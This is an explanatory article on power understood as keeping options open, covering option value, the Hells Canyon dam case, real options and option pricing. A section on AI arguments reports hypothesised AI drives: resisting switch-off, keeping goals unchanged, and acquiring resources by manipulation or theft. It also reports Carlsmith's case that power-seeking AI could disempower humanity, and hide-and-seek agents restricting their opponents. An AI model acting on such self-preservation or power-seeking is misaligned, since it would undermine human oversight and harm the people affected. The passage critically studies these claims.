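# Power as keeping many futures reachable: options, reversibility and what they cost

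## The idea that power is having many futures open

One account of power holds that an agent is powerful when many different futures remain open to it. An agent here is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, a company, an army or a computer program. The account competes with older ones that identify power with wealth, office or command. Part of its appeal is that it can explain them, because money, health and rank all let their holder bring about things that would otherwise be out of reach. Economists use a version of the idea to weigh irreversible decisions, and traders use another to price the right to buy a share at a later date. Since the late 2000s, people have also used it in arguments about how advanced AI systems would behave.

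### Money in hand or a ticket

Suppose that on Monday Anna has 100 euros, and Ben has spent his 100 euros that morning on a non-refundable, non-transferable train ticket to Lyon for Saturday. A state is the situation an agent is in at a given moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. Anna's state includes the money, and Ben's includes the ticket. A goal is a ranking of the ways things could turn out, from worst to best. An option is a future course of action that an agent may take but need not. A reachable future is a state or course of events that the agent could still bring about from its current state. Anna's reachable futures include spending Saturday in Lyon or Marseille, buying a new coat, and still having her 100 euros at the end of the month. Ben can go to Lyon or stay home on Saturday, and his money is spent either way.

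Ben's choice is irreversible, meaning that it permanently rules out some possibilities he had before. In this strict sense, nearly every choice is irreversible. Even if Ben had received a refund of 90 euros, he could not have bought anything that costs 95. The important questions are usually how much a choice rules out and whether the agent will miss those possibilities.

Anna is better placed than Ben if the train still has seats on Friday at the same fare, because she can then do everything he can and more. But if the train fills up on Wednesday, Ben can get to Lyon and Anna cannot, so each has a future open that the other lacks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks most real choices are like the second case, since almost every action closes off something that a different action would have left open.

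### Three claims

People who connect power with open futures may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to another:

1. Options are useful for most goals. Whatever an agent turns out to want, more available courses of action make it likelier that one of them leads there.
2. Having options is what power consists in.
3. An agent does better by keeping its options open.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Anna's money is useful for most things she might want, but only because she can spend it. If she keeps every option open until she dies, she never goes anywhere. Bostrom (2012) gives a more extreme case in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A brain is one of the most general-purpose assets an animal can have,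 but it takes energy to run, and an animal that will never move again has few decisions left to make.

An option's usefulness also doesn't determine whether an agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, so an agent can do worse by its own standards if it pursues an option that serves one goal but sets back the others too much.

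The claim about what power consists in has a different weakness, which is that a careless definition makes it trivial. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites a loose definition by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, on which power is whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Under that definition, no argument is needed to show that power is useful for most goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quoted by Tarsney, objects that such definitions make the thesis easy to establish and, for the same reason, uninteresting. Defining power by the range of an agent's options at least partly avoids this problem, because an agent may have no use for additional options. But anyone who uses this definition has to say what counts as an option.

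*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by which goals she could attain and how reliably she could attain each one. Goals she has no chance of attaining add nothing. If she can pick any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it, her power is log₂ k, the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to k. Eight sure goals give a power of 3, and sixteen give 4. Because of the logarithm, power adds up across unrelated parts of a life. Four sure goals at work and eight at home make 32 combinations, which give a power of 5, the sum of 2 for work and 3 for home.

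Under this formula, a person with exactly one attainable goal has a power of log₂ 1, which is zero, however valuable the goal. An heir who is certain to be crowned but can bring about nothing else has no power by this definition, though many people would call her powerful. Whether someone accepts this result is a fair test of whether they believe the definition.

### Where the idea enters arguments about AI

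Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference presentation, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by its own standard. Extra space, time, matter and energy would help it play more and better chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

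Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- survival,
- keeping one's goals unchanged,
- better thinking,
- better technology,
- more resources.

Keeping options open is not one of the five, and Omohundro listed no such drive either. Tarsney notes that even the concept of power plays little explicit role in these early papers, but he counts keeping one's options open among the shared subgoals that people have since proposed. He also shows how several of the older subgoals reduce to it. An agent that no longer exists can, in effect, only do nothing. An agent that survives can also do nothing, along with much else, so its set of possible futures is larger and contains the other. Free information works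 the same way, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Keeping one's goals unchanged fits less well, because a fixed goal affects which reachable future an agent picks but may not change how many it can reach.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) explicitly links power to options. He argues in six steps that AI systems with faulty objectives could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. He writes that one way to think of the power such systems would have reason to seek is as the number of options available to them, and that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". The new term makes the hypothesis sound tamer and more plausible. It also helps answer the objection that most people do not spend their lives chasing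 power. Carlsmith replies that for most people the returns are too low. Few people find it sensible to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

That reply concedes that the matter depends on what an agent must give up to keep its options open, and Thorstad's objection concerns the same point. To argue that catastrophe follows, one must show that agents would want options enough to disempower humanity for them, and the usefulness of options for most goals does not establish this. He mainly criticizes *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), in which Alexander Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that keeping options open tends to be the best policy for most goals.

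### Power to and power over

Everything so far concerns what philosophers call "power to", the ability to bring things about. In ordinary speech, "power" at least as often means "power over", the ability to make other agents do what one wants. A rich hermit has a good deal of "power to" but perhaps no power over anybody, while a parking attendant can make a stranger move a car but may have few other choices all day.

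Philosophers disagree about how power to and power over are related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* sets out the main positions. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over as a special case of power to, because imposing one's will on others is one of the things a person may be able to do. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the word "power" has two fundamentally different meanings, which no single account can cover. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that even power to is a matter of social relations, so the two are aspects of a single concept. The example of Anna's 100 euros gives this view some support, because the money can get her to Lyon only if a railway accepts it and a driver turns up.

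If Allen and Lukes are right, the reachable-futures account covers both "power to" and "power over", because other people's obedience is one more thing an agent may be able to bring about. If Pitkin and Wartenberg are right, it covers only "power to", and anyone who moves from "this agent will want options" to "this agent will want to rule" has switched to a different kind of power. Arguments about AI make this move and need a reason for it, which is usually scarcity. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, argues that where others hold the resources, a system will have a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

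Carlsmith describes an experiment that shows a mild form of the transition. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to get in using a ramp. The hiders then learned to seize the ramp early and lock it inside their own room. Carlsmith points out that the ramp was of no obvious direct use to the hiders. They took it because the seekers could use it. The hiders did not command the seekers, who still moved as they liked, but they had begun to limit what the seekers could reach. Whether controlling others generally beats keeping one's own options open is a separate question, and a later case about bargaining bears on it.

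### The best of several options

One piece of mathematics underlies most of what anyone can prove about the worth of options. Call the worth of each option V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₙ, and suppose that these are uncertain. The expected worth of an option, written E[V], is its average over all the ways things could turn out, with likelier ways weighted more heavily. Then

E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ max(E[V₁], …, E[Vₙ]).

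The left side is the average result when the agent sees what every option is worth before choosing the best. The right side is the average result when the agent commits in advance to the option with the best average. In every outcome, the best option is worth at least as much as any particular one. Averaged over outcomes, choosing the best option each time therefore does at least as well as always choosing the same option, including the one with the highest average.

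An example shows roughly how big the gap is. Suppose each option's worth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each option's worth independent of the others. One option alone is worth 1/2 on average. The best of n options is worth less than x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The average worth of the best option is then the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1).

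| Options | Average worth if the agent learns first | Average worth if it chooses blind | Gain to an informed agent from the last option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 1/90 |

As the middle column shows, an agent that must choose without learning anything gets 1/2 on average whether it has two options, nine or a million, because each is as good a guess as any other. More options help only if the agent learns something about them before choosing. Even partial information helps somewhat. If the agent can find out the worth of just one of two options, it should take that option when it is worth more than 1/2 and otherwise take the other. This gives 5/8 on average, compared with 1/2 with no information and 2/3 with full information.

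Bostrom defines the value of information in the standard way, as the expected result of the best decisions made with it minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. In the example with two options, that is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the information would not change any decision. He adds that the model does not cover cases where other agents can see what an agent knows.

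The last column can be compared with the cost of keeping each option. Suppose that every option after the first costs 1/20 to keep available. The second and third are then worth keeping, the fourth breaks even, and the fifth costs more than the 1/30 it adds. The figures also assume that the options differ. Two seats on the same train to Lyon always have the same value, so the second seat adds nothing.

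The same numbers apply when the uncertainty is about the agent's goal. An observer who has no idea what an agent wants can treat the worth of each outcome to that agent as a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows what it wants and takes the best outcome it can reach. Averaged over all the goals it might have, it gets 9/10 if it can reach nine outcomes and 1/2 if it can reach only one. This observer's average is the sense in which options are useful for most goals. If Anna has wanted to go to Lyon all along, being able to reach Marseille adds nothing for her, and her best move on Monday is to buy the ticket before the train fills up.

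## A dam in a canyon: choices that cannot be undone

The economics of irreversible choices grew partly out of a dispute over dams on the Snake River. The river runs along Idaho's border with Oregon and Washington through Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The canyon is a good place for dams because a large volume of water flows between steep, narrow walls. Salmon spawned there and in the streams above. According to a history of the canyon by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, allowed the Idaho Power Company in 1955 to build three in the upper canyon. Two groups of utilities then competed to build a single high dam downstream. Private companies proposed High Mountain Sheep, 670 feet tall with a reservoir 58 miles long. Public utilities proposed Nez Perce, which would also have wiped out the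 salmon runs of a large tributary. The Commission licensed High Mountain Sheep in February 1964, by three votes to two according to Time's *One Worth Waiting For*.

The Department of the Interior had asked the Commission to wait. Its press release *Interior Recommends Against Immediate Power License on Middle Snake* (1960) argued that a treaty with Canada would make room for other hydropower projects in the region, so the dam could wait while researchers worked on getting salmon past it. The Commission went ahead, and the department challenged the licence in court. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), Justice William Douglas wrote that the Commission had assumed that someone must build the dam now. It had never found that delay would be against the public interest. The Court sent the case back and told the Commission to consider whether there should be a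 dam at all.

Research had already come too late at Idaho Power's three dams upstream. The company's licence required it to pay for studies of how to get fish past the dams, but work on the first dam, Brownlee, began in 1956, the same year as the studies. Oregon's fish commission wanted the turbine intakes at least 120 feet down, below the depth where it expected young salmon to swim. Because the reservoir also had to provide flood control, intakes that deep would have required a more expensive concrete dam. Idaho Power built a rock-fill dam with shallow intakes and hung a plastic net across the reservoir to steer the fish away. By November 1960 a Washington state fisheries official was reporting that the system had failed, and in December 1963, when the dam was five years old, the Commission ordered the company to abandon the system. None of the three dams has a way through for fish.

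### What the canyon was worth

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, had studied the canyon before. In *The Hells Canyon Case*, he and Eckstein argued that ordinary benefit–cost methods could evaluate even the services of a dam project that nobody sells. When the Commission held new hearings, Krutilla testified about the loss of the wild canyon itself, a cost that economists had mostly ignored. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti published the analysis in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972).

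The economists measured the dam's benefit as the money it would save compared with the cheapest other way to generate the same electricity. That saving shrinks over time, because other power plants wear out sooner than dams and their owners replace them with more efficient ones. Allowing for this lowered the dam's gross benefits by no more than about a tenth, but it cut the net value by about half because hydropower was only slightly cheaper to begin with. The benefits of a wild canyon, by contrast, grow over time. Nobody can make another Hells Canyon, and the economists expected the number of people wanting to use it to grow by about 10 per cent a year at first. They also expected each visitor to value it more as incomes rose.

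They could not put a price on everything the canyon offered, so they calculated how much the wild canyon would have to be worth in its first year for its growing benefits to match the dam's shrinking ones. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, which makes $1.09 a year from now worth $1 today, the dam was worth $13,809,000. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) calculated that each dollar of first-year benefit from the wild canyon was worth $172.35, counting all later years. Dividing $13,809,000 by $172.35 gives a threshold of $80,122. Using surveys by state game agencies, they estimated the first-year benefit from fishing and hunting alone at $895,000, about eleven times the threshold. A conventional comparison would have set the $895,000 against the dam's average benefit of $2.9 million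 a year and favoured the dam.

The highest threshold in any of the cases they published was $147,422, so the conclusion does not depend on their exact inputs, but it does depend on the canyon's benefits growing, as every case assumes. If those benefits had stayed at $895,000 a year forever, they would have been worth about $9.9 million at the same discount rate, less than the dam. Steady growth of roughly 2.5 per cent a year is enough to make them worth more.

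Fisher and colleagues modeled irreversibility by letting a planner develop wild land but not restore it. If the planner could lend the canyon to a power company for ten years and get it back intact, comparing the two uses year by year would be enough. Since the canyon can't be restored, the planner should sometimes turn down a dam that would be profitable today, because the canyon will soon be worth more left wild. This holds even if the planner knows the future exactly.

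The restriction is a simplification. Fisher and colleagues acknowledged that developed land may go wild again, but thought it might do so far more slowly than a planner would want. The removal of four dams from the Klamath River in Oregon and California partly supports this. Contractors had finished the work by October 2024, and biologists found Chinook salmon above the sites within weeks, though the fish had been shut out for about a century.

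### What Congress decided

The Commission never licensed the dam again. *Public Law 94-199* (U.S. Congress, 1975) created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the Commission from licensing any new dam inside it. *S. 322* (Cannon, 1975), a memorandum to President Ford, recommended signing the bill and attached the views of the agencies concerned. The budget office supported the bill but noted that the river could have produced as much power each year as 11 to 18 million barrels of oil, depending on the design. The power industry estimated that a coal plant to replace the smaller project would cost about $500 million more to build than the dam.

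That last figure came from an interested party and concerned a different design. Still, it is much larger than both the 1972 estimate of the dam's value and the roughly $154 million that the 1972 method gives for the wild canyon's fishing and hunting. Fisher and colleagues had foreseen that their forecast might fail, and pointed out that a decision not to build can be revised later, for example if the long decline in energy costs reverses.

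Of the agencies that Cannon consulted, only the Federal Power Commission asked for a veto. Its chairman, Richard Dunham, cited a power shortage in the region and warned that the bill would "foreclose the opportunity of this nation to use these potential sites". Like the dam's opponents, he argued for keeping options open, but the option he wanted to keep was building the dam. A law protecting the canyon is easier to reverse than a dam. Congress can repeal a law, and in this same Act it cancelled the Asotin Dam, which it had authorized downstream in 1962. Engineers can remove a dam, but they can't be sure of restoring the salmon runs and old riverbanks.

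### Waiting in order to learn

Fisher and colleagues made a forecast and compared the two uses as though it were correct. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, working separately, considered a planner who expects to know more later. They found that such a planner should be more reluctant to make an irreversible choice, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

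An example with two periods shows why. A dam built now yields 6 in each period. A wild canyon yields 4 in the first period. In the second, it yields 14 if people turn out to value it highly and 0 if they don't, and the planner thinks these equally likely. If the canyon is still wild in the second period, the planner can build the dam then and get 6. Leaving out discounting, the average results are:

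| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Preserve, then decide without learning anything | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Preserve, learn the canyon's value, then decide | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Without learning, the planner will leave the canyon wild in the second period, because the wild canyon is worth 7 on average (the mean of 14 and 0) and the dam yields only 6. The freedom to build later is then worth nothing. A planner who learns the canyon's value first will keep it wild if the value is 14 and build the dam if it is 0, which gives an average of 10. The increase from 7 to 10 is an example of the expected-maximum inequality from the previous section.

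Arrow and Fisher called the gain from learning, here 14 − 11 = 3, the quasi-option value. Someone who replaces the uncertain 14 or 0 with its average of 7 ignores this gain, compares 12 with 11, and builds. The correct comparison is between 12 and 14, which favors waiting. Planning with averages makes people choose the irreversible action too often, which Henry named the irreversibility effect.

The result holds only if the dam is irreversible, the planner expects to learn more about the canyon's value, and the planner is free to act on that information. If the planner could remove the dam after the first period at no cost, building now would yield 6 and then an average of 10, for a total of 16. That is better than preserving, because the planner could learn just as well with a dam in place. If no information is coming, preserving is worth 11 and the planner should build. The same is true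 if information arrives but a law forbids building later, because the planner could not act on bad news about the canyon's value. Learning also adds nothing if the canyon is sure to be worth at least 6 in the second period, because the planner would then leave it wild whatever the news.

By this reasoning, Interior's position in 1960 was the best one: no dam yet, and no ban. The department expected to learn something about salmon, the Commission could still issue a licence afterwards, and the treaty with Canada meant that little would be lost by waiting. In the table, a permanent ban is worth 11, which is less than building, so the 1975 Act needs another defence. One is that in the 1972 forecast the canyon was worth more wild than dammed, even if nothing more was learned. Another is that the Commission, which had approved the dam in 1964, might have made a bad decision if left free to choose.

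### Two meanings of option value

Burton Weisbrod had introduced the term "option value" ten years earlier, in 1964, for a slightly different idea. He considered a park whose entrance fees do not cover its costs. Its owner would close it, but many people who have never visited, and are unsure whether they ever will, might pay something to keep the option. The owner can't easily collect this money, so the park may close even though keeping it open would be better for everyone. Later economists defined Weisbrod's option value more narrowly, as the amount a person would pay now for guaranteed access beyond the expected value of their visits. This amount depends on the person's attitude to risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value doesn't require aversion to risk, and it concerns a decision-maker who will learn something before choosing.

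In their study of Hells Canyon, Krutilla and Cicchetti cited Weisbrod and listed the option value of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife among the losses they had not measured. They left it out because the value of fishing and hunting was enough to justify preservation. They added that option value could decide closer cases, and that finding a practical way to measure it was a research priority.

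Michael Hanemann clarified in 1989 that Arrow and Fisher's quantity, 3 in this example, is the value of information to a planner who has already decided to preserve in the first period. For a planner who has not yet decided, learning raises the best available result from 12 to 14, so it is worth 2. This is also the margin by which preserving beats building, and it is closer to what a firm wants to know when deciding whether to delay an investment. The two values differ because, without learning, preserving is worse than building by 1. That 1 has to be subtracted from the 3 to get the advantage of keeping the canyon wild.

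### When better information favours acting

Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can push the first decision either toward or away from the choice that keeps more options open, and he gave conditions for each. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore does not extend to every decision.

Suppose a farmer has a tank of water. Using it this season earns 3, and storing it earns nothing. The next season is equally likely to be wet or dry. The farmer can plant a hardy crop, which earns 6 in any weather, or a thirsty crop, which earns 10 if the season is wet or there is stored water, and 0 otherwise. Without a forecast, using the water now and planting the hardy crop earns 9. Storing it and planting the thirsty crop earns 10, so the farmer should store the water. Now suppose a reliable forecast will arrive before planting. A farmer who has used the water can plant the thirsty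 crop before a wet season and the hardy crop before a dry one. This earns 8 on average, plus 3 from this season, for a total of 11. Storing the water still earns 10, so the farmer should use it.

Using the water is irreversible, and storing it leaves the farmer able to do more next season. Better information still favours using it, because the forecast is worth 2 to a farmer without stored water and nothing to one who has it. In the canyon example, information is worth 3 to a planner who has preserved the canyon and nothing to one who has built the dam, so there it favours preserving. In both cases, better information favours the first move that leaves more use for it. Options and information can be substitutes, as they are for the farmer, so an agent who expects to be well informed may need fewer options.

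### When both choices are irreversible

The dam also looked like the only irreversible choice because the example left out where the electricity would otherwise come from. The Federal Energy Administration supported the ban on damming the canyon but told the White House that other sources of electricity, such as nuclear and coal, would have to replace the dam. Keeping the canyon wild therefore closed off some futures elsewhere, because coal plants are expensive to build and hard to sell for any other use, and much of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the air for centuries.

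Climate policy has this problem on a larger scale. Emissions today rule out some cooler futures, and most of the money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, even if warming turns out to be mild. A government cannot decide which of these losses to avoid just by trying to keep its options open.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. A government can cut emissions now at an unrecoverable cost C, or wait until it learns whether warming is severe, which has probability p. If it waits and warming is mild, it saves C. If it waits and warming is severe, it pays C anyway and also suffers a permanent loss L from what it emitted in the meantime. Cutting now costs C, and waiting costs p(C + L) on average. Cutting now is therefore better when

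pL > (1 − p)C.

The left side is the average permanent damage from waiting, and the right side is the average waste from acting too soon. With C at 4 and an even chance of severe warming, the government should act now if L is above 4. If the chance is one in ten, L has to be above 36. The formula does not include the number of futures that each policy leaves reachable.

Economists have found the same ambiguity in more detailed models. Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that the irreversibility of emissions matters only if a government that receives bad news would then want negative emissions. Otherwise it can correct for having emitted too much by emitting less later. Money spent on pollution control cannot be recovered, so the case for delaying that spending can be stronger. In 1997 Alistair and David Ulph showed that the standard conditions under which learning favours caution do not hold in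 a basic model of global warming, although caution is still right if a government would later want to cut emissions further than it can.

Recent work has put more weight on the size of possible damage. In a 2019 paper, Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner priced carbon dioxide the way financial economists price a risky asset. People in their model dislike risk and learn about climate damage over time. The best carbon price started high and was expected to fall as uncertainty resolved and cleaner technology became cheaper. This supports acting early, but much of that support depends on how strongly people in the model dislike severe outcomes. Someone less worried about them could accept the same facts about irreversibility and choose a lower price.

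## A factory and a call option: what finance can and cannot say about an agent's options

The planner at Hells Canyon had no market price to look up for the freedom to decide later. In financial markets that freedom has a price, because traders buy and sell it as a contract. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset, such as a share in a company, at a fixed price (the strike). The right ends on a fixed date (the expiry). Using the right is called exercising the option.

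Suppose the strike is $100. If the share trades at $130 at expiry, the holder pays $100 for something worth $130 and gains $30. If it trades at $70, the holder doesn't buy the share and gets nothing. In general, the payoff is max(S − K, 0), where S is the share price at expiry and K is the strike. The holder cannot lose more than they paid for the option. The seller must deliver the share if the holder asks for it, and charges for this obligation.

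### How a market sets the price

An option can be priced by copying its payoffs with other assets. This is better than forecasting the share price, averaging the option's payoffs, and discounting the result for time and risk, because investors disagree about forecasts and about how much to discount for risk. *Black, Merton, and Scholes* (Duffie, 1997) gives a small example.

A share costs $100 today and will cost either $102 or $98 tomorrow. The interest rate is zero. A call option with a strike of $100 will therefore pay either $2 or nothing. An investor can copy that payoff by buying half a share for $50, using $49 of borrowed money and $1 of her own. Tomorrow her half-share will be worth $51 or $49, and after repaying the loan she will have $2 or nothing. The copy costs her $1, so the option must also cost $1. At $1.20, traders could sell the option, spend $1 on the copy and keep 20 cents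 without risk. At 80 cents, they could do the reverse.

The calculation does not use the probability of a rise. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the share will rise should think the option a bargain at $1, but she should also think the share a bargain at $100, and the copy still costs $1. As Duffie explains, beliefs and attitudes to risk affect the option's price through the share price and the interest rate. If most investors were almost certain of a rise, the share would already cost nearly $102.

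Black and Scholes (1973), in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, did the same for a share whose price moves continuously. They assumed that its percentage changes are random with a constant spread, that it pays no dividends, that the interest rate is known and constant, and that anyone can trade and borrow without extra costs. An investor who holds the share and sells the right number of call options against it, adjusting that number all the time, has a position with no risk. It must then earn the riskless interest rate, and only one option price makes that true:

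C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the current share price, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years and r the interest rate. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the share's yearly returns, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d. The share's expected growth does not appear in the formula. Robert Merton supplied the argument from a riskless position, and his *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) extended the theory.

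Greater volatility always makes the call more valuable, because the holder gains more from a larger rise but loses no more from a larger fall. In the one-day example, if the share could move to $110 or $90, the option would pay $10 or nothing, and copying it would cost $5. In the full formula, with S and K at $100, a year to expiry and no interest, raising volatility from 20 to 40 per cent raises the price from about $7.97 to about $15.85.

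### When to stop holding on

In the standard theory, the holder of a call option on a share that pays no dividends should never exercise it before expiry, even if the contract allows it. Suppose the share is at $130 and the strike price is $100. Exercising yields $30, but the option sells for more than that, because its holder has not yet paid the $100 and can still avoid a loss if the share falls below that price.

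Dividends change this, because they go to whoever owns the share. Suppose the share is about to pay a $20 dividend and will then be worth $110. Exercising now still yields $30. If the holder waits, exercising will yield only $10, though the option is also worth whatever the protection and the delayed payment add. If those add less than $20, the holder should exercise just before the dividend. The cost of keeping the option is the income from owning the asset.

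Jensen and Pedersen (2016) showed in *Early option exercise* that Merton's rule can also fail when borrowing, trading or selling borrowed shares is expensive, and they documented billions of dollars' worth of early exercise. A holder who cannot sell the option for its full value may do better to exercise it and take the share.

### The widget factory

A real option is a practical choice, such as when to build, analysed like a financial option. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a widget factory. Building it costs $800, which the firm can never recover. The factory makes one widget a year forever, starting at once, and has no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

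If the firm builds now, it earns $100 immediately and an average of $100 in every later year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, this income is worth $1,100 today, so the factory has a net present value (income minus cost, both in today's money) of $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever this number is positive.

If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. The factory will then be worth $1,650, a gain of $850 over its cost. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only $550 and the firm won't build. An even chance of $850 a year from now is worth $425/1.1, or about $386, today. Waiting is worth about $86 more than building now. Pindyck treats the $386 as part of the cost of building now, because building uses up the option. The full cost is about $1,186, more than the $1,100 that the factory is worth.

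The $86 has three parts. By waiting a year, the firm loses the $100 from the first widget, saves $72.70 by paying the $800 later, and gains $113.60 by avoiding a 50% chance of owning a factory worth $250 less than it cost. This last amount is a quasi-option value, as in the dam planner's case. The lost $100 corresponds to the dividend in the call option.

If the good price were $200, or $1,000, waiting would still be better by the same $86. A higher good price raises the value of building now and of waiting equally, because the firm will own a factory in that case either way. The advantage of waiting depends on how low the bad price is, because waiting lets the firm avoid building a factory it would regret. Waiting is better only if the bad price is below about $67. Ben Bernanke called this the bad news principle in 1983.

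Pindyck shows that even in this example the firm should build now if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a rise is above 88 per cent. In *Lectures on Real Options*, Pindyck (2008) also puts a price on flexibility. A chance to build now or next year for $990 is worth as much as a chance to build now or never for $800.

### How long to wait

Most prices don't settle after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, considered a firm that can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost I at any time to get a project worth V, where V keeps moving at random. The firm holds a call option that never expires, with I as the strike. It should invest as soon as V reaches

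V* = β/(β − 1) · I,

where β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

Here r means what it did for the share, and σ is now the volatility of the project's value. The new term, δ, is the cost of waiting, which is the yearly return, as a fraction of V, that the owner of a finished project receives and the owner of the option doesn't. β is always above 1, and the option's value is proportional to V raised to the power β. Greater volatility brings β closer to 1 and raises the threshold.

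With r and δ both at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, β is exactly 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel reached the same multiple for what they considered reasonable values. With r still at 4 per cent, the formula gives these thresholds as multiples of cost:

| Volatility σ | δ = 4 per cent | δ = 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.42 | 1.11 |
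| 20 per cent | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 30 per cent | 2.76 | 1.78 |

Building too early is often a small mistake. With the values that give a threshold of 2, a firm that builds when V is 1.5 times the cost earns 0.5 times the cost and gives up an option worth about 0.56 times the cost, a net loss of about 6% of the cost. But a firm that builds when V equals the cost earns nothing and gives up an option worth a quarter of the cost.

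If δ is zero, the firm should never build, however valuable the project becomes. If δ is very large, the firm is choosing between building now and never building, and the ordinary rule of building whenever V exceeds I is right again. An agent that always keeps its options open behaves as though δ were zero.

Uncertainty therefore makes the firm more valuable and less active. Pindyck thinks this helps explain the oil industry in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices had become more uncertain. Companies paid more than ever for the right to drill offshore while spending less on developing the oil they had. Measuring those companies by the value of their options would have led to a different conclusion than measuring them by output.

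Waiting is useful only if the news arrives by itself. Pindyck changes the example so that the firm can build only this year, for $1,200, but can first spend $50 to learn which way the price will go. Building without the research would lose $100 on average. If the research shows that the price will rise, the factory is worth $1,600, so paying for research and building only on good news gains $150 on average. Here the firm has to act to have a useful option. Drug trials and prototype aircraft work the same way, since each stage buys information and the right to pay for the next stage.

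### What carries over to an agent's futures

Several features of a call option also describe an agent choosing among reachable futures:

- The agent has a right without a duty. It can ignore a future that turns out to be bad.
- Its loss is limited to what it paid to get the option and keep it.
- As in the dam example, uncertainty adds worth only if the agent learns something before choosing.
- Waiting has a cost, like the dividend that goes to the shareholder, and the agent should act once this cost outweighs the protection that waiting gives.

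The last two make the advice to keep options open testable, because they identify when it would be wrong. But finance can't put a number on most of an agent's options, because the copying argument needs something to trade. Pindyck uses it to confirm the $386 by combining the option to build with a sale of 8.5 borrowed widgets. The combination is worth −$425 next year whichever way the price moves. This works if widgets, or something whose price moves exactly with theirs, are for sale. Pindyck says that a firm with a new product unlike any other can still compare its strategies directly, but that no theory gives the correct discount rate without assumptions about what the firm's owners or managers want.

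A tradable option has the same price for everyone because a holder who has no use for the share can sell the option. Most of a person's options cannot be sold, so their value depends on what the person wants. A place at medical school is worth a great deal to someone who may want to be a doctor and nothing to someone who never will. An observer who does not know an agent's goals has to assume a probability distribution over them to value such options, and the answer depends on that distribution.

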